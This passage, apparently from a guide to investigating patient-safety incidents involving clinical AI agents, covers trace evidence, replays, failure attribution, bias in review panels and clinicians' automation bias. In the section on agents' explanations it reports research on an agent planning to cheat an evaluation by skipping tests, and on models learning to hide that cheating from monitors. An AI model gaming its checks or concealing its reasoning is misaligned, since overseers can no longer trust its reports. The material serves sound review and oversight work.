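A hospital that runs an agent on its own computers may have most of this evidence already. If a vendor runs it, the hospital should write to the vendor at once, identify the patient and the period, and ask it to suspend any deletion. The request should cover the agent's inputs and configuration as well as its outputs.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much full traces help in locating the cause of a failure. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems that did web research and programming, and had AI tools look for the component and step responsible. With full traces, their default tool found the right component in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the system description, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. A vendor that sends only the agent's final messages therefore withholds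 much of what reviewers need.

While it waits, the hospital can reconstruct part of the run from its own information. Its record system may log which data the agent's account opened and when, and the pharmacy knows what it received. In the metformin case, the laboratory system's access log would contain no request from the agent, which would be enough to reveal the missing connection without the vendor's help.

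The hospital may also be able to make its own copy of future traces. Chen and colleagues placed a small program between the agents and their language models that recorded every request and response without requiring changes to the agents. A hospital could do this if the agent's traffic passes through its own network, but not if the vendor runs everything elsewhere.

For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues propose that developers give investigators secure access to the system, on site if necessary. A hospital could at least ask the vendor to rerun the case while a hospital reviewer watches. The hospital's right to either will depend largely on the contract. If the vendor refuses, reviewers should record the refusal and the questions it left unanswered.

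### Running the agent again

In a replay, reviewers run the agent again on the preserved inputs to see whether it behaves the same way. They need the same model version, settings, system instructions and tool responses. They must also disconnect the real tools, or the replay may send a second prescription to the pharmacy.

A faithful replay can be hard to arrange. If reviewers connect the agent to today's patient record, they test it on information it did not have at the time. If they use saved tool responses, the agent may take a different path and make a request that has no saved response. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods that rely on replay need an environment that responds the same way every time.

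Even a faithful replay can miss a fault by chance. If a fault appears in a share *p* of runs, the probability that *n* replays all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Twenty replays miss a 5% fault 36% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing that fault at least once requires 59 replays, and a 1% fault requires 299. Twenty clean replays can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a fault that appears in as many as 14% of runs. A vendor's report that it "could not reproduce the problem" after three reruns is therefore very weak evidence that there is no fault.

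Replays are more informative when reviewers change something. In the metformin case, the agent would probably renew the drug in every unchanged replay, because nothing in its input suggests a problem. Reviewers could then add the kidney result and run the case again. If the agent refers the case to a doctor in every run, the missing result explains the renewal. If it still renews the drug in five of 20 runs, it has a second fault, and connecting the laboratory system won't be enough.

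Chen and colleagues tested this approach by letting an AI tool rerun the failed system from a suspected step under different conditions and check what happened. The tool found the right step in 33% of runs, compared with 30% with the trace alone, and was hardly any better at finding the right component. The gain was small even though the researchers had the code and a working copy of each system, which hospitals will often lack.

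### Finding the step where a run failed

Even with a complete trace, reviewers may struggle to find the step where things went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together on web research questions. Three experts looked for the "decisive error" in each failure, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took about 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure of roughly 15% to 30% of their answers.

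The researchers then gave the logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the exact step, which was a different one, was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the right one, the best method reached 43% on the logs from their hand-built system, which were generally longer.

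Newer models and methods do better on the same material. In 2025, the best method found the exact step in about 9% of the hand-built system's logs without being given the correct answer to the task. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 found it in 28%. The method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found it in 34%, although it was tested on only about 29 of these logs. Across five sets of failures, that method's accuracy with the better of two models ranged from 23% to 62%.

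Qi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They added 486 failed runs of their own, 400 from simulated customer service and 86 from programming, to several existing collections. Seven recent models averaged between 20% and 31% at identifying the exact step. The researchers' own method, which checks whether the agent later repairs each error, averaged 34%. On the programming runs, which averaged 120 steps, the seven models scored 7% to 17% and the new method scored 24%.

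A reviewer who finds a mistake in a trace still has to show that it contributed to the failure, because failed runs contain many mistakes that did not. Qi and colleagues examined 50 failed runs and found 381 errors, or between seven and eight per run. Of the errors other than the one critical error in each run, the agent later repaired 62%, and another 7% remained but had no effect.

Later steps can also look worse than the error that led to them. In one run that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps trying to recover. A tool that scores each step separately tends to pick one of those later steps as the cause. Their method corrects for this by estimating how much each later step depended on earlier ones and shifting suspicion back to the steps it relied on. Reviewers can do the same by hand. When they find an obvious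 error, they should ask which earlier step supplied the information behind it.

People also disagree about which step failed. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. The experts often had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first. The longer logs took each expert about 31 minutes.

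Models seemed poor at this task mainly because earlier tests accepted only one answer, according to In and colleagues. When they compared the models' ranked lists of steps with the experts' combined votes, all the models did far better than chance. The argument is partly right, since it makes little sense to mark a model wrong for choosing a step that one expert also chose. But disagreement among experts can't explain all of the errors. In the customer service runs, Qi and colleagues' annotators agreed almost perfectly (0.91 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance), yet the seven models found the right step in only 42% to 53% of cases.

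The definition of the failed step could also affect whom a hospital blames. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive mistake. Chen and colleagues choose the point at which failure became inevitable, so if a later checker was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, they attribute the failure to the checker. Suppose the clinic expected its nurse to check each metformin renewal. The failed step would be the agent's renewal under the first definition and the nurse's glance at the summary under the second. Neither definition would identify the decision not to connect the laboratory system, because that decision is not in the trace. Reviewers should therefore also save the emails, approvals and meeting notes from the agent's setup.

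None of these studies used clinical agents, and they included only failed runs. Hospital reviewers often don't know whether the agent failed. If they ask an AI tool to name the step where the agent went wrong, the tool may name one even when the agent did nothing wrong.

### The agent's own explanation

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and reviewers may want to read this text as the reason for the action. It is worth saving. Ezell and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who studied an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning showed that it planned to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests of its code.

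Reasoning text that shows no sign of cheating is weaker evidence than text that does. Baker and colleagues also found that if developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it can learn to hide the cheating rather than stop. A hospital will rarely know whether a vendor trained its model this way. Ezell and colleagues also cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that led to its answer.

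Questioning the agent afterwards gives even weaker evidence. The answer comes from a new run, possibly of a newer version, with no memory of the original run beyond what someone saved. If the agent can read the old trace, it can produce a likely explanation, but so could another model. The wording of the question may also steer the answer. If a reviewer asks "Why did you ignore her kidney function?", the agent may well apologise for ignoring a result it never received.

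Results from In and colleagues suggest that a convincing explanation is easy to produce. When they asked GPT-5.1 several times to find the failed steps in another system's log, it often chose different ones. Yet a judging model rated the quality of its combined explanations at 7.6 to 8.3 out of 10, using the experts' explanations as the reference. The experiment didn't measure how accurately an agent explains its own actions, because the model was reading another system's log, but it does show that reviewers shouldn't treat one fluent explanation as conclusive.

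Reviewers can check a stated reason by comparing it with the tool calls. If the agent wrote "kidney function checked" and the trace contains no laboratory request or result, the statement is false. Reviewers can also change the fact the reason cites and replay the case. For example, the agent may have written that it renewed metformin because the patient reported no new symptoms. If it still renews the drug when the patient reports vomiting and confusion, her answer about symptoms probably had little to do with the decision. Until a reason has passed one of these checks, the review should record it as something the agent wrote and keep it out of the findings on cause.

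### AI tools that help reviewers read traces

A trace of 100 steps takes a long time to read, and some reviewers will want an AI tool to help. Barke, Goyal and colleagues built one at Microsoft and tested it on 170 failed runs (*AgentRx*, 2026). The tool derives rules that the agent should have followed, checks each step against them, and lists every violation with the evidence. A language model then uses the list to choose the critical step. Barke and colleagues reported that the tool located this step 75% better than earlier methods, on average.

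The tool did less well in tests by Qi and colleagues, averaging 23%, slightly below the 26% the same language model achieved when simply asked for the failed step. They were promoting a rival method, so their comparison needs independent confirmation. Even so, reviewers would do better to use the tool's list of violations, which they can check against the trace, than to rely on its choice of the critical step.

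As a safeguard, Qi and colleagues' method reports an error only if it can quote both the agent's mistaken statement and the instruction or fact that contradicts it. A hospital could require this of any tool it uses, and reviewers could then check each quotation in seconds. Qi and colleagues still advise people to verify important diagnoses before using them in high-stakes settings.

This safeguard would not help in the metformin case. The agent never received the kidney result, so nothing in its trace contradicts the renewal. A tool that reads only the trace could report that every step was correct, and a busy reviewer might close the case. Someone who knows the patient's history has to compare the trace with the full record.

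If a hospital uses AI to read traces, In and colleagues' results support combining models from different developers. Models from different families disagreed with one another more than repeated runs of one model did, and mixed groups matched the experts' rankings better than any single model. A hospital should avoid relying only on the model that powers the agent under review, because it may miss the same things again. People should read the trace and write down their own view before they see the tool's answer, or they may just look for evidence that supports that answer. Traces contain patient data, so the hospital needs to know where each tool sends them.

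Mui and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with reports by annotating case narratives, sorting large numbers of cases into categories and looking for patterns across events, while people make the final classification and assign the corrective actions. According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), some health care organisations already use AI tools in safety work, but there is little real-world evidence of their benefits or risks. Some of the quality leaders in its network hope to spot patterns earlier. Others fear that AI will oversimplify complex events, especially when the original investigation was thin. If investigators left the laboratory system out of their report, an AI summary of that report will leave it out too.

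## Finding the causes and judging the agent's reasoning

Once reviewers know what the agent did, they have to work out why the patient came to harm. In the metformin case, the missing laboratory connection, the agent's renewal and the nurse's quick glance all contributed. If the review names only one as the cause, the other two will go uncorrected and could harm another patient.

### Tracing where risk entered

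Mui and colleagues propose tool-in-loop attribution, in which reviewers trace a case in stages. Reviewers start with the patient's situation and the AI system's input, then examine the output, the screen that displayed it, the user's interpretation, the action that followed and the effect on the patient. Finally, they examine how someone noticed the problem and how the institution responded. At each stage, they look for risk that entered there or passed through unchecked.

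In the metformin case, the risk began with the input and went unnoticed at the summary, nurse and pharmacy stages. The clinic's failure to act on the blood test was a separate weakness that would have existed without any agent. A change at any of these points might have protected the patient.

The path shows reviewers where to look, but they still have to explain what went wrong at each point. The London Protocol's contributory factors can help with this.

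### The four-part classification

Mui and colleagues then classify each event under four headings so that a hospital can compare cases:

- The trigger is the condition that exposed the weakness.
- The mechanism is the process by which the AI system, or the workflow around it, produced the risk.
- The clinical pathway is the way the event affected care.
- The corrective action is what the institution will change.

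The methotrexate case shows how this works. A model recommended a refill at a daily dose of a drug that arthritis patients normally take weekly. The trigger was an incomplete transfer of the patient's medication history and a pill bottle labelled with a daily dose. The mechanism was that the model followed the bottle's label and did not detect a well-known hazard. The clinical pathway was an inappropriate recommendation that could have caused severe harm if the doctor had accepted it.

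Mui and colleagues list five corrective actions for this case. Ordinary software would check the frequency of every methotrexate order, and staff would verify the medicines of new patients. Doctors would see a warning when outside records for a high-risk drug are incomplete, pharmacists would review high-risk refills, and the hospital would monitor similar refills. The frequency check would also catch the mistake if a doctor made it without AI.

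Triggers and mechanisms can be hard to tell apart. Mui and colleagues give missing input data as an example of a trigger, so the absent kidney result would count as one. But a reviewer could also argue that the woman's kidney failure was the trigger and the missing connection was the mechanism, since it is how the renewal process produced the risk. Either answer is defensible, but a hospital that switches between them will struggle to count how often missing data contributes to harm.

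Most events involving an agent also need more than one chain of four entries. The metformin case needs one chain for the agent's renewal, another for the nurse's check and a third for the blood test that nobody acted on. Each has its own mechanism and probably its own corrective action.

### Who should sit on the panel

Mui and colleagues recommend a standing group with clinical, informatics, patient safety and operational members, plus pharmacists or specialists when a case requires them. For the methotrexate case, the group would include at least a primary care doctor, a pharmacist or rheumatologist, and someone who knows how outside records enter the system. When an agent has acted through tools, the group also needs a member who can read its trace.

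The panel should be independent of the people who develop the AI or manage the vendor relationship. It should report to the hospital's patient safety or quality committee, and it needs the authority to assign corrective actions to clinical, informatics and vendor teams. Independence matters in the metformin case because the manager who approved the launch without a laboratory connection would clearly benefit from a finding that the nurse was careless. The manager and the vendor should answer the panel's questions but leave before it decides on the causes.

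### How far the classification has been tested

Mui and colleagues tried the classification on five outpatient cases. Besides methotrexate, the cases involved an antibiotic that interacts with the blood thinner warfarin, a child's antibiotic dose, a contraceptive pill for a woman with a previous blood clot, and steroids around surgery. Two clinicians applied all four headings to each case and agreed on all 20 classifications.

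This result is weak evidence of how reliable the method would be in a hospital. The researchers constructed the cases by giving written scenarios to Claude Opus 4.7 and, for the contraceptive case, Gemini 3.1 Pro. No patient was involved, and neither model acted on its own. The paper identifies the raters only as "SB" and "PM", which match the initials of two authors, Sanjay Basu and Paulius Mui. Both worked on the method, so they probably shared an understanding of the headings that an outside reviewer would lack.

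The task was also fairly easy. The intake form for each case already states what the model got wrong and what it should have recommended, whereas a real panel has to establish both. The published classifications are phrases and sentences, not choices from a fixed list of categories, and raters can agree that a sentence is right more easily than they can independently pick the same category.

Even if the raters had been independent, five cases would be too few, because with complete agreement on all five, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the framework prospectively and that its reliability needs testing across reviewers, institutions and tools. For now, hospitals can use the headings to organise a discussion, but they shouldn't treat the resulting categories as measurements.

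### Judging the agent on what it could have known

To judge the agent's reasoning fairly, reviewers need to know what information it had, what else its tools could have fetched, and what its instructions were. Different faults can lead to the same harmful renewal, as these invented variants of the metformin case illustrate.

| What reviewers find | Fault | What to examine next |
|---|---|---|
| No kidney result reached the agent | Missing data | Who decided what the agent could read, and why no rule covered a missing result |
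| The result was in the input, but the agent treated it as normal | Wrong inference from good data | Whether the agent misreads similar results for other patients |
| The agent identified kidney failure and renewed the drug anyway | Right inference, wrong action | The agent's instructions, the order it sent, and the checks that should have blocked it |
| A clerk asked the renewal agent to choose a new dose, and it did | Task outside approved use | Why the software accepted the request, and whether staff knew the limits |

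Missing data does not always excuse the agent. In the methotrexate case, the input included the patient's diagnosis and a suspicious dose, and it stated that the old records gave no frequency for the drug. The researchers had also instructed the model to name any missing information and explain how that information would change the recommendation. The model still recommended the daily refill, with routine monitoring and blood tests in six weeks. Incomplete data triggered the error, but the model also drew the wrong conclusion from the information it had.

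The metformin agent had no such clue. Its designers could have written a rule that stopped any metformin renewal without a recent result, but did not. Retraining the model to reason better about kidney disease would not have helped this patient.

Another of Mui and colleagues' examples, a medication error, covers the third row of the table. They call its mechanism "detection-action dissociation", in which a system detects a dangerous interaction but still recommends the drug. To establish whether this happened, reviewers should compare the agent's written reasoning with the order that was sent. The two may also differ because the agent prepared the right order but a fault in the connecting software sent the wrong one.

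When someone used the tool for an unapproved task, the panel should examine more than whether the answer was correct. Mui and colleagues want hospitals to review clinicians' use of unapproved consumer AI as a failure of governance and workflow as well as a possible model error, because nobody had validated or monitored the tool for that purpose. They cite the SAFER Guides, American recommendations on the safe use of electronic health records, which say a hospital should evaluate a tool before use, document its policy, verify that clinicians have had training, and keep monitoring. If the hospital skipped these steps, the panel should say so even if the agent performed the task well.

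### When a right answer hides unsafe steps

An agent can also reach the right result through unsafe steps. Suppose it renews a man's metformin, but the trace shows that it opened the laboratory results of another man with the same surname. Both men have normal kidney function, so the prescription is correct and nobody is hurt. If the first man's kidney function had been poor, the same steps would have led to a dangerous renewal.

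Baydili and colleagues argue that evaluation should cover the reliability of the whole integrated system. In a case review, this means checking the agent's steps as well as its final order. Reviewers would ask whether the agent opened the right record, whether the result was recent enough, and whether it checked for a newer prescription before sending the renewal or only afterwards.

Reviewers shouldn't treat every misstep as a near miss, however, because agents make many errors that they later correct. If the agent opened the wrong record, noticed that the date of birth didn't match and then opened the right one, its check worked. If it never compared the dates of birth, the patient escaped harm only by luck. To tell these cases apart, reviewers can ask whether the same steps would have been safe for a patient with a different result.

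An agent's unsafe steps are rarely reported when the outcome is good. A hospital that already samples its agent's work at random can look for these steps by asking reviewers to read the full trace in some of the sampled cases, including ones where the prescription was clearly correct.

### Would the outcome have been different?

Reviewers also have to consider what would have happened without the agent, and what would have happened if the agent had acted correctly. The answers can differ. The first helps the clinic decide whether to use the agent at all, and the second helps show whether fixing it would prevent similar harm.

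For the metformin case, "without the agent" could mean that a doctor renewed the prescription or that nobody did and the woman ran out of tablets. Past practice can suggest what a doctor would have done. If the clinic's doctors had checked kidney results before 80% of metformin renewals, a doctor would probably have caught the problem. A correct agent would have referred her to a doctor, who would then have had to act in time. Neither comparison can prove what would have happened to this woman, so reviewers should report a likelihood and explain their reasons.

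Even if reviewers find that a doctor would have made the same mistake, the agent's fault still matters because it affects the clinic's other metformin patients.

The best published example of such a review covers a decision support tool rather than an agent that acts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The tool reads the clinician's notes during a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal, with red for safety-critical concerns. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access. For the others, the tool ran in the background and stored its alerts without showing them.

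Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the ten-week study, five about patients whose clinicians lacked the tool and seven about patients whose clinicians had it. Reviewers judged whether there had been a lapse in care, how severe the event was, and whether the tool had contributed to harm or could have reduced it.

| Reviewers' finding | Clinicians without access | Clinicians with access |
|---|---|---|
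| An alert might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed it | 3 | 3 |
| The tool did not suggest a safer alternative | 0 | 3 |
| The notes lacked key details, or the patient left before care was complete | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. The tool had silently produced several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician had no access to it. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access. Alerts had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but reviewers could not tell whether the clinician saw them.

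This review is unusually informative because the alerts were stored, so reviewers could read what the tool had produced during the visit instead of guessing what it might have recommended. They still had to assume that the clinician would have followed the advice, which a later trial suggests is optimistic. Clinicians in that trial fully followed only 19.5% of 1,000 red alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest.

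Korom and colleagues report that the tool's advice did not actively cause harm in any of the cases. But there were only seven relevant reports, so the true share of cases in which it caused harm could be as high as 35% at 95% confidence, even if staff reported a representative sample. OpenAI, whose model powered the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The three cases in which the tool offered no safer alternative involved a child's misdiagnosed peptic ulcer, a drug unsuitable for early pregnancy and an overlooked positive test for stomach bacteria. Korom and colleagues concluded that the tool had not changed the course of these visits. But a correct tool might have prevented the lapses, so its faults are still worth fixing. Reviewers should also consider whether a clinician checked less carefully because no warning appeared.

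### What the later trial found

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomised trial of a later configuration of the same tool, run at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failure occurred within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that the tool improved outcomes, although a modest benefit remains possible.

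There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths. A study physician reviewed each one with the principal investigator, and an independent panel of family physicians, which made the final judgement, attributed none to the tool. This is stronger evidence than the 12 safety reports, because researchers telephoned patients after three and 14 days rather than relying on staff to report harm. But finding no events caused by the tool among about 4,700 patients is compatible with a rate of about one in 1,600, and Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm.

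The panel also read the 1,000 red alerts and judged 4.2% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. An analysis of causes that covered only patients who came to harm would have missed most of that advice. Clinicians could ignore the tool's advice, so an agent that carried out the same recommendations itself might have a different safety record.

Another way to estimate what would have happened without AI is to record the clinician's plan before the AI contributes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) did this at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Clinic physicians, who examined and treated the same patients, then assessed both plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also compared the plans with laboratory results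 for common conditions.

A hospital could copy this design while trialling an agent by asking clinicians to write down their decision before they see the agent's. If something went wrong, reviewers would then have a record of what the clinician would have decided. Once the agent works alone, there is no such record, and reviewers have to rely on earlier practice or ask several clinicians to decide the same case afresh.

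### Hindsight and outcome bias

By the time a panel meets, everyone knows that the woman on metformin ended up in intensive care. Hindsight bias makes an event look more foreseeable once people know the outcome. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* notes that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff called this the "knew-it-all-along" effect. He and Ruth Beyth examined it in a 1975 paper on how people remember the probabilities they had assigned to future events. The effect is well established. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that identified more than 800 articles on it.

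Outcome bias is slightly different. It means giving the result too much weight when judging the decision that came before it. A reviewer might accept that nobody could have foreseen the harm and still judge the agent more harshly because the patient died.

Researchers have studied outcome bias in medicine since at least 1991, when Caplan and colleagues published a study in *JAMA* on how outcomes affect physicians' judgements of whether care was appropriate. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports a more recent experiment, in which 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands scored diagnostic decisions in six written cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave either a good or a bad outcome. On a ten-point scale where 5 or below meant insufficient performance, the same decisions averaged 6.26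 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one.

In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people three invented incidents (a fall, an X-ray problem and a wrong dose), together with the findings of an investigation. The events in each incident stayed the same, but in different versions the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm, or died. Participants rated staff responsibility at 2.99 out of 5 when there was little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died.

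That difference is small, but the patient's outcome also affected what people recommended. When the patient died, 34% of the public participants chose at least one punitive recommendation, compared with 25% when there was little or no harm. Among the 41 experts in patient safety or investigation, ten did so when the patient died and six when there was little or no harm. Experts assigned less responsibility to staff overall, so expertise seems to help, but the outcome still affected their judgments. There were few experts, and Lea and colleagues recruited through social media, so the exact percentages may not apply to hospital investigators.

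None of these experiments involved judging an AI agent. The bias could lead reviewers to blame the agent more after a death, or to blame the clinician who trusted it. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, a paper on acute care, suggests that short written cases may underestimate these biases, because reviewers with a full record can search it for signs that confirm the bad outcome. A long agent trace may make the problem worse, since 100 steps give reviewers plenty to search.

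### Disagreement between reviewers

Reviewers also disagree when they read the same record. In the Penda study, 108 physicians rated visits for errors without knowing whether the clinician had used AI Consult. Although they had reference examples, video training and regular chances to ask questions, two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.22 for treatment errors to 0.29 for errors in ordering tests. The treatment score corresponds to agreement on roughly 60% of visits, compared with about 50% by chance alone.

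These physicians rated ordinary visits from the notes, while a panel can interview people and discuss the case. Still, if trained physicians often disagree about whether an error occurred at all, independent panels are unlikely to agree on its trigger and mechanism every time, despite the perfect agreement Mui and colleagues reported.

A panel's verdict on whether an event was preventable may depend partly on its members' backgrounds. In the experiment by Lea and colleagues, members of the public rated the incidents as more avoidable than clinical experts did (4.31 compared with 3.78 out of 5). Ratings stayed close to 4 whether the patient was unharmed or died.

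Replacing physicians with AI raters would not solve the problem. Ratings from GPT-4.1 and o3, two OpenAI models, agreed with physicians' ratings slightly more often than physicians' ratings agreed with each other. But GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors from AI Consult, while the physicians' ratings showed a 12.7% reduction. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that satisfy a language model. An AI rater could rate an agent's work too favourably for a similar reason.

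### Judging before the outcome is revealed

The most direct remedy for outcome bias is to keep the outcome from reviewers until they have judged the decision. Someone outside the panel would prepare a file that stops at the moment the agent renewed the metformin. Each reviewer would write down what the agent should have done with that information, how likely harm seemed, and whether the agent's steps were sound. Only then would the panel read about the admission to intensive care. A reviewer who wanted to change an answer afterwards would have to point to a fact that was available at the time.

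A reviewer who receives a file from a safety panel can guess that something went wrong. The hospital can make this harder to guess by mixing the case with several ordinary renewals. The clinician who reports an event usually knows how it turned out, so the hospital should also ask a reviewer who doesn't know the outcome to fill in the "expected safe output" on Mui and colleagues' form. In a small clinic where everyone has heard about the patient, that reviewer may have to come from elsewhere.

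Nobody has yet established how well this works in incident investigations. Lea and colleagues list blinding, staged disclosure, training and independent verification as measures that still need testing. They describe the belief that awareness overcomes bias as a common fallacy, so warning reviewers about bias is unlikely to be enough. Still, blinding a written file takes little effort, and the trainee experiment suggests that knowing how a case ended can shift a score by one point out of ten.

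Agweyu and colleagues had a panel judge treatment failures without knowing whether the clinician had used AI Consult or seeing its advice. This protects against prejudice for or against AI, but the reviewers still knew what had happened to the patient. A hospital can adapt the method by removing labels from the file, so that reviewers judge a renewal without knowing whether a doctor or an agent made it. They can study the trace afterwards.

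In the trial, two reviewers judged each case separately, discussed any differences and called in a third if they could not agree. *Adverse events in prehospital emergency care* offers some support for discussion, citing research in which group consensus was more reliable than independent reviewers. But Lea and colleagues warn that groups can drift towards a shared opinion or overlook information that only one member has. Writing down separate judgements first keeps a record of any disagreement, which may be useful evidence that a standard is unclear.

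Some disagreements will remain, and the panel can record them without delaying the fix. One member may think the agent should have asked about kidney disease, while another thinks its designers never gave it a reason to. Both can agree that the clinic must stop renewing metformin without a recent kidney function result.

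## How clinicians and the agent affected each other

The panel in the metformin case needs to establish what the nurse could see and do that day, and whether anything the staff had entered earlier misled the agent. If it concludes only that she failed to check the renewal, the clinic won't know what to change. She may not have realised that software wrote the summary, or she may have known but had dozens of other renewals to approve before lunch.

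### What the clinician knew and could do

Reviewers can ask five questions about each clinician, in this order:

1. Did the clinician know that an agent was involved?
2. Did they see what it had produced?
3. Did they have the time and information to check it?
4. Did they understand who was supposed to act next?
5. Could they have stopped the agent before its action reached the patient?

A "no" to an early question can make later ones irrelevant. If the nurse never opened the summary, for example, the panel needn't ask how carefully she read it, but it should find out why she didn't open it.

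The third question often takes the most work. Suppose the nurse could have looked up the kidney result in a separate program, but this would have taken two minutes and she had 60 renewals to approve in an hour, so she had no time to do it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people are more likely to defer to an AI tool when its output is harder to verify. Reviewers should therefore do the check themselves, at the same workstation, and time it.

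The fifth question covers whether the screen had a stop button and what else affected clinicians' ability to stop the agent. For example, an agent might send an order automatically unless somebody objects before a deadline, or a nurse might have the button but expect trouble from a physician if she used it.

Reviewers can't answer these questions from a workflow diagram. In *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) point out that placing a nurse at the end of a workflow doesn't show that her review was informed, timely or independent, or that she could interrupt the system. Of the 28 reports they examined, 13 described systems that met their definition of an agent, and only two of those 13 evaluated nurses and the AI working together in live care.

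### A simulation with planted errors

Some of the clearest evidence on how well clinicians catch AI errors comes from a simulation described in Biro and Ratwani's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*. In the study, published in 2025, they and their colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply, and asked them to edit the replies before "sending" them.

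Four drafts contained errors. One had a typo in a drug name, and another gave outdated vaccination advice. A third understated the urgency of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs emergency treatment.

The physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one caught all four. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error. So between four and eight physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in.

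Ratwani's spoken figure of 75%, reported by Healthcare Innovation, is higher than the two-thirds average but matches the miss rate for one of the four drafts. For that draft, only five of the 20 physicians flagged the possible ketoacidosis. The 75% is at the upper end of the range, and the average better summarizes the whole simulation. Neither figure estimates how often physicians miss errors in real messages.

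Real miss rates could be lower than in the simulation because a physician in practice may know the patient and has more reason to care about the reply. They could also be higher if real drafts contain fewer errors, since people tend to watch a reliable system less closely and more than a fifth of the simulated drafts had errors. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

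After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. A clinician who tells reviewers that she trusted the agent because it was usually right may be giving an honest account of why she missed an error.

### Other experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

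More recent work has found that language models can lead physicians both to correct errors and to make new ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer written questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with the sources it cited. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

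The cited sources seemed to affect whether physicians resisted bad advice. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that none of the sources supported the model, but in only eight of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Reviewers should still save any sources the agent displayed and check whether they supported its claim or merely covered the same disease.

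Training in AI may not be enough to prevent the problem. Chanda and colleagues cite another study in which flawed suggestions from a language model reduced the accuracy of physicians who had received this training.

Several other trials found a benefit or no significant effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. In another, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In the third, by Everett and colleagues (2026), physicians diagnosed better with AI whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion.

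A chatbot that interviewed real patients before they saw a specialist didn't seem to change what the specialists wrote. Researchers looked for signs that the specialists had copied its assessments, but could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had its reports from those of physicians who didn't, according to *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. This is useful evidence against routine copying, though a comparison of whole groups could miss a few patients whose physicians followed a bad report.

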